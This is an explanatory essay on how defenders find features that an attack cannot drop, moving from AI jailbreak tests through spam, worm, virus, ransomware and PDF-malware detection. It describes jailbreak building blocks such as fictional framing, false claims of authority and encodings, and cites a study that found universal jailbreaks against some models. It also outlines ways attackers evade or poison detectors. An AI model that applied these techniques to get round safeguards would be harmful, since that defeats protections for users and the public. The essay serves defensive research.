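# Features an AI misuse attempt must keep to succeed, and the safeguards built on them

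## What does it mean for an attack to have features it must keep?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce code. Misuse means using a model to cause harm on purpose, such as to run a fraud or break into a network. Companies that offer models to the public regularly encounter misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counts 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse alone in the year to March 2026.

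Developers respond with safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Examples include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and running a classifier, a second program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same sense in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Constitutional Classifiers* that such a jailbreak in effect turns the model into one with no safeguards.

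### Why matching the wording fails

The obvious safeguard is to keep a list of prompts that have worked, add new ones as they turn up, and block anything that resembles them. This stops people who copy a prompt from a forum, but few others.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of seven models by the research organisation FAR.AI, show how quickly a list of known attacks becomes outdated. They gathered 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. They mostly adapted these rather than copied them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism carries over to new wording. Even under restrictive rules, such as using at most one encoding at a time, the blocks combine into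 more than 100 million distinct attacks.

The team drew 1,000 combinations at random from that space. Of these, 63 were universal jailbreaks against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 were against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning they succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful questions in at least one domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither did a test of 500 combinations that an experienced tester chose by hand. So rewording does not beat every safeguard, and those two models were presumably protected by something better than a list of wordings. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work where fixed prompts fail.

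Wording is a surface feature, meaning a property of an attack that the attacker can change and still succeed. Obfuscation is changing the form of a request, answer or program while keeping what it says or does, and it includes misspelling, translation, encoding and turning text into a picture. Stated purpose is a less obvious surface feature. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot into a crowd. Without the stated purpose, the request is just a question about getting a gun, which many lawful buyers ask. For half of their test questions, they therefore wanted requests whose harm lay in the technical content, and they asked experts whether the same information could be requested with an innocent framing. The experts partly disagreed about how harmful the chemistry and explosives requests were.

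Unlike the list, that check with the experts starts from what an attacker cannot drop without failing. For a language model, the natural candidate is the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm (working instructions, working code, or an executed action). Another is uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than with the other means available. An attacker who gets past every safeguard gains nothing if the instructions do not work or any library would have supplied them. Where AI misuse has such features, where a provider can observe them, and where they fail are open questions that no one can answer without first defining the features.

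### A definition

A feature F is necessary for a goal G at a point of observation O if every attack that achieves G shows F at O. A point of observation is a place where a defender can record what happens, such as the text a user sends, the text the model writes, or a log on a server. Security papers also call a necessary feature an "invariant". *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls such features in malicious PDF files "conserved features".

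By this definition, every attack that achieves G shows F at O. In symbols, P(F at O | the attack achieves G) = 1. Anything that does not show F at O is therefore not an attack that achieves G, so a detector that flags every appearance of F at O misses no successful attack, however the attacker words it. The definition does not limit how much harmless traffic the detector also flags. Because "every attack" includes attacks nobody has thought of yet, confirming cases can never quite prove that F is required, though a single counterexample disproves it.

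The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Level 5*, a page in a guide to detection in computer security from the American non-profit MITRE, reserves its top grade for traces that are "unavoidable by any implementation" of a technique. Its example is the scheduled task, an instruction to Windows to start a program at a set time, which intruders use to keep their own software running. An intruder can create the task with a typed command or in other ways, which a detector that looks only for the typed command will miss. But Windows writes an entry for the task in one part of the registry, the system's store of settings, however the task is created.

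Whether a feature is necessary depends on the goal, G. The registry entry is necessary if G is "create a scheduled task", but not if G is "have my program start again tomorrow", because Windows offers other ways to arrange that. According to the guide, such traces may change when MITRE redefines the technique. The choice of goal matters even more with language models. Hardly any feature is necessary for getting a model to write one forbidden sentence. A defender has far more to look for when the goal is to carry a non-expert through a long scientific process, because the attacker then needs, according to Sharma and colleagues, to reliably get accurate and specific answers to the vast majority of the questions that come up.

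A defender can just as easily miss a necessary feature by looking in the wrong place. The registry entry, for example, does not appear in a log of typed commands. When an attacker asks a harmful question in cipher, the user's message may contain nothing recognisable even though the model answers in plain text. An attacker who instead asks in plain text for an answer in cipher can leave the question readable but hide the answer.

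The definition also depends on the attacker's resources, since "every attack" has to mean every attack that this attacker can mount. David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks the traces of an intrusion by how much it hurts the intruder when defenders block them. File hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom because changing one unused bit produces a completely different hash. A new internet address is also very easy to get. A new domain name has to be registered and may take a day or two to become visible everywhere. Halfway up, Bianco imagines a scanning tool that sends web servers a name with one stray space in it. The space is trivial to remove, but the intruder must first work out that defenders are using it to detect the tool. Behaviour is at the top, because an intruder who can no longer use a familiar behaviour has to learn a new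 one.

This suggests a graded version of the definition. Let c be the minimum resources needed to achieve G, and c′ the minimum needed to achieve G without showing F at O. The strength of F is the difference, c′ − c. If the difference is zero, F is a surface feature. If no attack can achieve G without F, the difference is infinite and F is strictly necessary. Otherwise, F is necessary for attackers with resources below c′ and optional for those with more. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* similarly measures a detector's robustness by the time, resources and money an adversary must spend to evade it. Many of the features that defenders call invariant are probably necessary only in this graded sense, which is still very useful against attackers short of money or skill.

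### Correlated, necessary, sufficient

Spam is a familiar example of how these notions differ. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes a filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. The filter gives each word a probability of indicating spam, picks the fifteen most informative words in a new message and combines their probabilities. On Graham's own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

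Before that, Graham had tried simple rules. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam, with 1.2% false positives. The piles of spam and legitimate mail were the same size, so more than 98% of the messages containing "click" were spam. The word was very nearly sufficient to identify spam but far from necessary, since some 800 of the 4,000 spams didn't contain it. The statistical filter also picked up less obvious signs, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text on a web page. It was as good an indicator as any pornographic term, but a spammer can switch to dark red without losing anything.

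A feature like this merely correlates with attacks, but it can still be useful. Graham responded to spammers' changing tricks by continually retraining his filter, so that a new misspelling soon counted against a message more heavily than the correct spelling had. This works when bad messages arrive by the thousand and a missed one takes a second to delete, but it is a poor plan when a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

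Bianco's pyramid contains the opposite case, a feature that attacks almost always need but that doesn't help defenders identify them. Unless someone carries the data out on a USB stick, an intrusion needs a network connection, which requires an internet address. Nearly every intruder therefore has an address, but so does every legitimate visitor. A particular address is informative, but the intruder can change it in a moment. In general, the more loosely a defender describes a feature, the more likely it is that all attacks have it, but the more harmless traffic has it too. Scheduled tasks have the same problem, because ordinary software and administrators also create them.

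Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, describe a procedure for managing this problem. The defender looks for sets of traces that will trigger a detection however the intruder carries out the technique, and prefers the sets most specific to malicious activity. The defender then adds exceptions for known harmless cases, using only values that are hard for the intruder to change, since otherwise the intruder will hide inside the exception. For behaviour that is still ambiguous, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) adds methods for judging intent from context and from other techniques that occur alongside it.

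### Spam, put to the test

Graham argues for filtering spam by content because spammers can get around every other barrier, but "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is." In the terms above, G is a sale, O is the text of the email, and F is a pitch together with some way to respond. If Graham is right, spammers can vary the wording but must keep the pitch and the means of responding.

Graham's essay predicts one way out for spammers, which is to send only a greeting, a neutral suggestion to look at something, and a link. The pitch moves to a web page, and only the link remains at O. A year later Graham (2003), in *Filters that Fight Back*, proposed that filters follow the links and judge the pages they lead to, which one existing filter already did in borderline cases. The defender thus moves the point of observation to wherever the payload has gone. Graham also wanted the filters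 to fetch the pages of blacklisted sites repeatedly to swamp the spammers' servers. Willison (2003), in *Fighting Filters and DDoS*, objected that vandals could use this to knock websites offline.

The link-only message also draws fewer responses, because a bland invitation attracts fewer people than a lurid one. By Graham's figures, spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue. If blandness halved the response rate, the spammer would have to send two million messages to find the same 15 customers. The pitch in the email's text is therefore necessary only in the graded sense, in that spam works less well without it. That was enough for Graham, because sufficiently dull pitches would make spam unprofitable.

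Image spam was a harder test. In 2006 spammers began in earnest to send their pitch as an image, with harmless gibberish as the text. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) report in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* that 4% of the spam they received between October 2004 and August 2005 had images attached, compared with 25% between April and August 2006. A filter that analyzed only the email's text could not detect the pitch. Fingerprinting the images did not help much either. Arndt (2006), a user of one statistical filter, complained in *Spam in Images* that senders were inserting random bits so that no two copies matched. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) describes a variant in which a single letter of a drug's name was a tiny image and the rest was ordinary text.

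The claim of necessity was therefore false for O as Graham had fixed it. Fumera and colleagues restored the claim by changing O again. They treated the text in the picture as a different "coding" of the same message, extracted it with character-recognition software and passed it to the usual kind of classifier. They expected spammers to respond by distorting the lettering, but they saw a limit to this, at least for phishing, the kind of spam that imitates a bank or another trusted sender. A phishing message has to look clean, so its author can distort the letters only so far before the message also stops fooling the victim.

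The other half of the claim, that spam must contain a way to respond, is false for some goals. Fierce Network's *Spammers using images to bypass anti spam filter experts say* mentions pictures advertising Viagra and pictures promoting a company's stock. The pill seller needs to include a link, an address or a telephone number, but the stock promoter doesn't, because a reader who believes the tip can buy the shares through any broker, and the promoter profits if the price rises.

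The requirement that remains is weaker than the one Graham started with. The recipient must be able to see, in the message or one click away, something understandable that identifies what to buy or do. This seems strictly necessary, but it is also true of every newsletter and receipt. Graham had put his zip code on a list of passwords so that receipts from online shops, which read rather like spam, would get through.

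Jailbreakers now use the spammers' picture trick too. The building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected include turning a request into an image of its text. But a spam filter had an advantage that a model's provider often lacks, because it received the whole email in one place and could follow any links in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The finished payload may then exist only on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can observe it.

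## What did defenders against worms, viruses and ransomware learn?

Unlike the finished product of AI misuse, malware (software written to do harm) has to run on the victim's computer, so defenders can always look for it there. For a long time they looked for signatures, patterns of bytes taken from malware they had already caught. Malware writers responded as spammers did, by changing the bytes. Researchers then looked for something malware writers could not change, first in the bytes an attack sends over the network, then in what its code does, and later in what happens to the victim's files.

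### Bytes that an exploit needs

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It infects each machine with an exploit, an input that takes advantage of a flaw in the machine's software. A fast worm can infect every vulnerable machine within hours or minutes, while experts in the early 2000s typically took hours or days to write a signature by hand. Researchers therefore built systems that collect suspicious traffic and extract signatures automatically. The early systems all looked for one long string of bytes that every sample shared.

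A polymorphic worm has no such string. It encrypts its code with a new key for each victim, so only a short decryption routine stays readable, and it disguises that routine differently each time. Virus authors were already doing this routinely by 2005, when Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Polygraph*, called it pure luck that worm authors had not yet done the same, since the tools were freely available. But they also noted that a virus's author can disguise every byte, because a user or another program runs the file, whereas a worm must first break into a particular piece of server software through a flaw that only particular inputs trigger.

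Newsome and colleagues sort a worm's bytes into three kinds. Wildcard bytes can take any value. Code bytes are the worm's own program, which a good disguise changes almost completely. Invariant bytes are those the attacker cannot change without breaking the exploit, and they come mainly from the message format and from memory addresses. A server reaches the faulty part of its code only if the message contains the right keywords, so the exploit must contain them. Exploits of the time also typically overwrote an address in the server's memory so that the server would jump to the attacker's chosen code, and few replacement addresses worked. For the worm Code Red, only six would have worked on both of the Windows 2000 releases the paper considers. The team surveyed more than fifteen known flaws and found that nearly all required invariant bytes in any successful exploit.

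Most of these bytes can't identify a worm on their own. The longest string shared by all samples of one test worm was the web protocol's version marker, which also appeared in 92.5% of harmless requests. The best single string, two bytes of the memory address, appeared by chance in 0.008% of harmless requests. Polygraph therefore combines strings. One type of signature requires all the strings, and a stricter type requires them in a fixed order. A third type gives each string a score and adds up the scores, much as Graham's spam filter combined evidence from individual words.

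To build an ordered signature, Polygraph lines up two samples so that their bytes match, then lines up the result with each further sample in turn. It awards one point for each matching byte and subtracts 0.8 for each gap, because maximising the number of matching bytes alone would produce bad signatures. Newsome and colleagues give the example of two strings that share the unbroken word "two" and also the letters o, n, e and z, scattered but in the same order. The scattered letters are the longer match, but a random string of 1,000 bytes has a 54.8% chance of containing them in that order and will hardly ever contain "two". With the gap penalty, the scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6, and "two" scores 3.

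The researchers tested this on perfectly disguised worms, simulated by filling every wildcard and code byte with random values. Signatures made from three samples caught every further copy of the worm. With only two samples, the signatures included strings that the samples shared by chance, so they missed all the other copies. Of 125,301 web requests recorded at an Intel laboratory, the signature that required all the strings flagged about three (0.0024%), and the version that also required them in order flagged about one. For a second worm, which attacked servers that look up internet names, neither type flagged any of a million harmless requests.

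These results are good, but an attacker can still interfere with how the system learns. Newsome and colleagues describe a worm that carries some fixed strings that the exploit doesn't need, waits for them to enter the signature, and then drops them. An attacker could also send out harmless traffic containing the invariant bytes before releasing the worm, so that a correct signature appears to cause false alarms. In both cases the exploit still needs the same bytes, but the defender has drawn the wrong conclusion about which bytes those are.

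### A proof, and what it assumed

A year later, in *Hamsa*, Li, Sanghi and colleagues set out to prove that a signature generator could resist such tricks. They divide a worm into the part that follows the message format, the part that takes control of the server, and the payload. They accept that the payload may differ completely from copy to copy. In their model, the attacker must put a certain set of strings into every copy of the worm but can fill the rest with anything.

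Hamsa builds a signature one string at a time. At step i, it considers only strings that keep the share of normal traffic matching the signature below a limit, u(i), and picks the one that covers the most suspicious samples. Some of those samples will be harmless traffic that the system collected by mistake. Let α be the share that really are worms. At each step, one of the truly necessary strings is available and would cover every remaining worm sample. A different string can win only by covering some harmless samples instead, and at most u(i) × (1 − α) of the pool is harmless traffic that matches. Each step therefore loses at most that many worms. Adding up the k steps and dividing by α shows that the signature misses at most this share of the worm samples:

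(u(1) + … + u(k)) × (1 − α) / α

With limits of 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, the sum is 0.35. If a tenth of the pool is harmless, the signature misses at most 0.35 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 3.9%. If a fifth is harmless, the bound rises to 8.75%. This is the worst case, and an attacker would have to know α to cause it. In one experiment, Li and colleagues put strings from normal traffic into each copy of a worm. Polygraph's signature then missed every copy, while Hamsa still found the correct signature.

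Hamsa also detected all 5,000 further copies of each of five test worms, and its signatures flagged between 0 and 0.18% of normal traffic. However, two of the five are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues made them with ready-made disguising programs, and one was an old MS-DOS virus, which does not need to break into a server. In these two, Hamsa apparently found byte patterns left behind by the disguising programs, which are surface features that happened to be stable at the time. Newsome and colleagues had seen such patterns in the output of one of the programs, Clet, and thought that its developers could remove many of them.

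The proof also assumes that necessary strings exist and are uncommon in normal traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a worm with no invariant bytes would escape every system that inspects content. They considered such worms possible but unlikely in practice.

### A flaw that accepts many spellings

Van Gundy, Balzarotti and Vigna pointed out in *Catch Me, If You Can* (2007) that the tests of Polygraph and Hamsa had relied on exploits that corrupt a server's memory. By then, such exploits were no longer typical. The security company Symantec had counted 2,526 new flaws in the second half of 2006, and 66% of them affected web applications. Many such flaws let an attacker send source code to a website, which then runs it. The attacker doesn't need to overwrite a memory address and can write the same instructions in a great many ways.

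The team wrote a 408-line program that disguises code in PHP, a common language for websites, and applied it to a test worm. They then gave Hamsa and Polygraph ideal conditions, with only genuine copies of the worm in the pool of suspicious traffic. From 200 copies, Hamsa produced a signature made up mostly of two-character strings that recurred by chance in the encrypted text, and it missed 91.84% of new copies. Polygraph's basic signatures missed none but flagged about half of all harmless requests.

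Polygraph did better when it sorted the samples into groups and wrote a signature for each group. It then missed 15.93% of copies when the signatures were unordered and 18.18% when they were ordered. Van Gundy and colleagues first reported 82.67% and 91.57%, but corrected the figures after finding that Polygraph gave inaccurate results in this mode. Even at the much lower corrected rates, a worm that gets about one attempt in six past the filter can probably keep spreading by trying more machines.

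Polygraph's basic signatures are the clearest example of what went wrong. They consisted of a few standard parts of a web request and the address of the site's main page. A worm that attacks through that page has to request it, so the feature is necessary. But every ordinary visitor requests the page too, so the feature does nothing to distinguish the worm from them.

Newsome and colleagues had credited their success to "the rigidity of many software vulnerabilities", which explains the difference well. Only a few exact values work when an exploit has to supply a memory address, but an attacker supplying source code can write the same instruction in countless ways. A language model accepts ordinary prose, which gives an attacker even more freedom.

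### What the code does

Defenders against viruses could not rely on an exploit. Their signatures typically described a sequence of instructions, and a virus author could reorder the instructions, insert useless ones, rename variables or substitute equivalent commands without changing what the program does. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues therefore proposed a detector that looks for behaviour. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2007), Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues worked out which disguises that detector can withstand.

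The detector compares a program with a template, a short description of malicious behavior. For example, a template might describe a loop that reads encrypted data from one part of memory, decrypts it and writes the result to another part, as polymorphic viruses do when they unpack themselves. The detector represents both the template and the program as graphs, in which each point is a command and arrows lead to the commands that can come next. It looks for commands in the program that match those in the template, allowing for different variable names, and then checks how data flows between them. If the template stores a value in one command and uses it in a later one, the program matches only if it leaves that value intact in between. The program can do anything else between those commands and still match, so adding useless instructions doesn't hide a virus.

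Dalla Preda and colleagues also give an exact meaning to the claim that a detector withstands a disguise. Let M be a piece of malware and T a method of obfuscation, so that T(M) is the disguised malware. Let D(P, M) = 1 mean that detector D reports program P as infected with M. For every M and P, the two properties are:

- D is complete for T if D(P, M) = 1 whenever P contains T(M), so it never misses malware disguised in this way.
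- D is sound for T if P contains T(M) whenever D(P, M) = 1, so it never raises a false alarm.

If a detector is complete for T, then whatever it looks for is necessary, in that every attacker limited to T has to keep it. The defender can therefore prove something about each known method of disguise, rather than reason about every attack that anyone might invent. A detector that is complete for a particular list of disguises may be possible, even though a perfect malware detector is mathematically impossible.

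By this standard, the 2005 detector is complete for reordered code, inserted useless instructions and renamed variables, but not for commands replaced with equivalent ones. It still compares individual commands to some extent, so a well-chosen replacement on every path through the program defeats it. The positive results also assume two idealised tools, one that recovers the program's graph perfectly from the file and one that always determines correctly whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. Real tools make mistakes at both tasks, and even turning a program file back into readable instructions can be difficult. A virus author could therefore defeat the real detector by confusing these tools, even with a disguise that the proof covers.

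Dalla Preda and colleagues then describe an idealised detector that compares only the effects of a program's commands, which are the sequence of changes to its variables and memory. Replacing a command with an equivalent one does not evade this detector. It handles renamed variables by giving them standard names in the order the program first assigns them values. Like extracting text from image spam, this converts many forms into one before the detector looks for the feature.

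More generally, the designer of such a detector chooses which details to ignore. One of the paper's theorems states that the detector is complete for any disguise that changes only those details. Completeness alone is therefore easy to achieve. A detector that ignores every detail is complete for all disguises, but it also reports every program as infected with every piece of malware. Polygraph's basic signatures for the PHP worm had a milder form of this fault. Dalla Preda and colleagues found no similarly general condition that guarantees soundness, so the designer has to show separately for each detector that it doesn't flag harmless programs.

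The framework only covers variants of malware that someone has already analysed, because an analyst has to describe the original's behaviour. But that description can be very sparse, including only the states that matter for security, such as network operations, and allowing any behaviour between them. For some kinds of malware, a defender can even ignore the program entirely.

### What happens to the files

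Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and its operators demand payment for the key. Signatures work badly against it because new variants are easy to make. In the 2016 paper *CryptoLock (and Drop It)*, Scaife, Carter and colleagues added a single character to one ransomware script, and two antivirus products that had recognised it no longer did. Their own system, CryptoDrop, watches the user's documents for signs that something is making them unreadable, instead of examining programs.

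To lock victims out of their files, ransomware has to read the files, write encrypted versions and get rid of the originals. Some variants overwrite each file in place, some first move it out of the documents folder and later move it back, and others write a separate encrypted file and delete the original. Scaife and colleagues looked for traces that these variants share and settled on three main indicators.

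The first is a change of file type. Encryption destroys the characteristic bytes that most formats have in fixed positions. The second is a loss of similarity. CryptoDrop computes a fingerprint of a file before and after a change, and uses the two fingerprints to score how similar the versions are, from 0 to 100. An edited document still resembles its earlier version, but an encrypted one should score close to zero.

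The third indicator is a rise in entropy, a measure of how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is

e = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if every byte value is equally common. Encrypted data comes very close to 8. CryptoDrop keeps a running average of the entropy of what each program reads and writes, and treats the program as suspicious when the average for writing is at least 0.1 higher than the average for reading. The margin is so small because many modern documents, including PDFs, are already compressed, and encrypting them raises their entropy only slightly.

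Each of these changes can have an innocent cause. For example, a new version of an office program may convert old documents to a new format, and compression raises entropy. CryptoDrop therefore adds points to a program's score each time the program does something suspicious, including deleting many files or reading many file types while writing only a few. When the score reaches a threshold, CryptoDrop blocks the program from accessing the disk and asks the user whether to let it continue. If all three main indicators occur together, CryptoDrop sharply raises the score and lowers the threshold, so it detects the program sooner.

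Scaife and colleagues argue that a harmless program is very unlikely to trigger all three indicators, because the probability is the product of the three separate probabilities. Multiplying them is only valid if the indicators are independent, which seems doubtful. A program that compressed documents and replaced the originals would presumably trigger all three for the same reason. A better argument for combining the indicators is that it makes evasion harder. An attacker can lower a file's entropy by padding it, but the padding also affects the similarity score. Making encrypted files keep their original format would cause similar trouble with the other two indicators. Scaife and colleagues claim only that evasion requires difficult compromises, not that it is impossible. The feature is therefore necessary in the graded sense, because combining the indicators makes it harder to do without.

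CryptoDrop's developers ran 2,663 suspected ransomware samples on a computer with 5,099 files in its documents folder. Most of the samples did nothing, in many cases presumably because the servers they needed had gone offline. CryptoDrop detected all 492 that attacked the files. The median loss before detection was 10 files, or 0.2% of the total, and the largest was 33. All three main indicators occurred together for 457 of the 492 samples. The number of samples somewhat overstates the evidence, because more than half belonged to two families and members of a family behaved much alike. CryptoDrop's detection of all 14 families, without any signature for them, is more informative.

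The number of files lost depended partly on the order in which the ransomware attacked them. One family, CTB-Locker, started with the smallest files, many of which were under 512 bytes. CryptoDrop's similarity measure does not work on files that small, so detection depended on its other indicators, and one sample encrypted 29 files before it was detected. When the researchers removed the small files and ran the sample again, it encrypted only 7.

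They also tried thirty common Windows applications. Only 7-Zip, a compression program, set off a false alarm, and none triggered all three main indicators. This is encouraging, but thirty applications on a test machine cannot represent everything people do with their documents over several years.

As with spam, the feature is necessary only for a particular goal. Scaife and colleagues mention that some ransomware locks the computer or steals information instead of encrypting files. A criminal who copies a company's documents and threatens to publish them can demand a ransom without changing the files. CryptoDrop would not detect this, because it looks for the damage done by encryption.

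### Catching it later

Disguising a program does not hide it from CryptoDrop, but CryptoDrop acts late. It can't detect ransomware until the program starts changing documents, so some files are lost before it can save the rest. The template detector can examine a program before anyone runs it. A network filter can in principle stop a worm before it gets in, although Newsome and colleagues warn that an exploit may already have worked by the time the last part of a signature arrives. In general, the closer to the harm a defender looks for an attack, the less the attacker can change without giving up the goal, but the less time the defender has to prevent the harm.

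How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Ransomware does its damage one file at a time, and losing ten files out of 5,099 is usually bearable. Defenders can also make the damage reversible. *ShieldFS* (2016), by Continella, Guagnelli and colleagues, detects suspicious file activity and keeps copies of the files that programs change, so it can restore the originals once it has identified an attack. But a company that offers a language model cannot take back dangerous instructions that a user has already read.

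### Dividing the work

CryptoDrop looks at files but keeps a separate score for each process, or running program. One piece of software can start several processes. Scoring them separately makes sense as long as a single process does most of the harm, as was generally true of ransomware at the time.

Some samples in the CryptoDrop test had already separated the evidence in a different way, by writing encrypted data to new files and deleting the old ones. This left CryptoDrop with no before-and-after pair to compare, and 22 of these samples avoided triggering the three main indicators together. CryptoDrop still caught those 22 after a median of 6 files because they produced so many deletions and high-entropy writes. A single process did all of this, so its score kept rising.

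In *The Naked Sun* (2019), De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues divided the work of ransomware among several cooperating processes, so that each one's behaviour looked harmless. Detectors that judged one process at a time missed the attack, even though it still encrypted the files.

Ransomware still had to change many files on the disk to encrypt a user's documents, but no single process had to change many of them. Defenders were wrong to assume that such widespread changes would also show up in the record of any one process.

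A defender can add up the activity of all processes, but the total then includes the user's legitimate activity. In the CryptoDrop test, Adobe Lightroom scored 107 while importing and editing pictures, against an ordinary threshold of 200. Two such programs sharing a score would have set off an alarm. A higher threshold would avoid that but let ransomware encrypt more files before detection. The defender would do better to combine only the processes that are working together. CryptoDrop can already suspend a family of related processes, but this helps only if the defender can tell which processes belong to it, and an attacker has an incentive to make them look unrelated.

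## How can necessary features be found and checked?

CryptoDrop's developers chose their indicators by watching what ransomware does and judging what it could not avoid. Such judgements can be wrong, as they were about the text of spam emails. Two other approaches are more systematic. A researcher can take a working attack, change one feature at a time and see whether the attack still works, or an analyst can trace every known way of carrying out an attack through the operating system and look for a point they all pass through.

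### Changing the numbers or changing the file

Tong and colleagues took the experimental approach in their study of malicious PDFs. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages and images, arranged roughly as a tree. It can also contain a script, a small JavaScript program, and most of the malicious PDFs in the study used one to attack the reader's computer.

The detectors in the study first convert a file into a list of features. SL2013 checks for 6,087 paths through the tree and records each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings, which leaves 961. PDFRate-B uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as whether particular keywords occur.

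Researchers who want to make a detector harder to evade usually simulate an attacker who edits this list of numbers directly. This feature-space attack is mathematically convenient, but the edited list may not describe any file an attacker could build. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, but a feature-space attack can add the object and reduce the file size at the same time. The number of edits is also a poor guide to their effect, because removing a single JavaScript tag can disable an attack that would still work after a lot of padding was added.

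A realizable attack changes the file itself and keeps it harmful. The main one in the study, EvadeML, randomly deletes, inserts and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated system where malware can do no damage, and gets the detector's score for it. It then changes the most promising variants again, for up to 20 generations of 48 variants each.

Other researchers call these problem-space attacks. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a paper on Android malware, discusses four conditions that such attacks are supposed to meet. The changes must be technically possible, preserve the malicious behaviour, survive simple cleaning of the input and look inconspicuous to people. *DroidBreaker* disputes the third condition because no machine-learning malware detector so far cleans its input. Preserving the malicious behaviour is the condition that matters for finding necessary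 features, because a variant that evades the detector but no longer does any harm doesn't show what an attack needs.

### Deleting one object at a time

Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function. To find such features, they delete each object from a malicious file in turn, rebuild the file and run it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the attack didn't need the object, and they cross its path off the list. They then replace the object at each remaining path with one from a harmless PDF, and keep the path only if this also stops the attack. This second test presumably eliminates objects that must exist for the file to open but can contain anything.

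Different files produce different lists, so the researchers merge them. For each feature, they count how many files stopped working without it and how many kept working. They drop the feature if at least three times as many files kept working as stopped. A feature that 10 files needed therefore stays on the list even if 29 others worked without it. A good share of attacks need each feature on the merged list, but some may work without it.

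Changing features one at a time can also mislead. Suppose a file has two triggers for the same script. The attack still works when only one is removed, so the procedure marks both as unnecessary, although the attack needs at least one of them. The procedure can also make a feature seem necessary when it is not. For example, an attacker may be able to move a script and its trigger to a new place together, but deleting one feature at a time would not reveal this.

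The procedure also relies on the sandbox to detect harm accurately. If deleting an object hides the harm from the sandbox without preventing it, the procedure wrongly counts the object as conserved. The study reduced this risk by using 500 malicious files, selected from 10,980, that the sandbox detected reliably. Its results may not apply to malware that a sandbox has trouble recognising.

### Why statistics miss these features

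The procedure found eight conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, seven among Hidost's 961 and four among PDFRate-B's 135. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. The others include the instruction to perform an action when the file opens and the page list that every PDF has.

It would take less work to let a learning algorithm pick the most useful features. Tong and colleagues tried this with sparse regularisation, which penalises a classifier for each feature it uses, so that it ignores most of them. When they set the penalty so that SL2013 kept eight features, only three of the eight were conserved. To include all the conserved features, they had to weaken the penalty until the classifier kept 510 features.

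More data would not show which features an attack needs, because the algorithm only looks for features that separate malicious files from harmless ones. A missing author name is a good clue that a PDF is malicious, because attackers often leave that field blank, but they could easily fill it in. The list of pages is not a clue, because harmless files have it too, yet the attack fails without it. The only way to tell whether a feature is necessary or just a habit of attackers is to change it and run the file.

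### Training against an attacker with limits

Tong and colleagues then used the conserved features to make the simulated attacker more realistic. Let x_M be the feature list of a real malicious file and x a disguised version. The detector's score f(x) is higher the more malicious the file looks, and c(x_M, x) is the cost of the changes. The attacker's problem is to

minimise f(x) + λc(x_M, x), with xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every conserved feature i

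The size of a change is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. When every feature is 0 or 1, this sum is the number of features changed. The researchers mostly set λ to 0.005, so changing a feature is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than 0.005. Without the condition on conserved features, the method is an ordinary feature-space attack.

They used the simulated attacker to retrain each detector:

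1. Train the detector on ordinary malicious and harmless files.
2. Run the simulated attack on every malicious file in the training data.
3. Add the resulting feature lists to the training data, labelled as malicious, and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds has passed.

They ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files that were not in the detector's training data. The table shows the percentage of these files that EvadeML failed to disguise.

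| Detector | Before retraining | Ordinary feature-space attack | Conserved features held fixed | EvadeML itself used for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

Holding the conserved features fixed helped. Without that limit, an attacker can delete the script from the feature list, and retraining then teaches the detector to flag harmless files. This is probably also why the detectors' accuracy on unaltered files fell further with ordinary retraining.

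Retraining against EvadeML does about as well in the table, but most of the detectors trained that way missed every attempt by another attack, MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files. The detectors trained with conserved features caught every attempt. MalGAN altered only the feature lists, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could make the same additions to real files.

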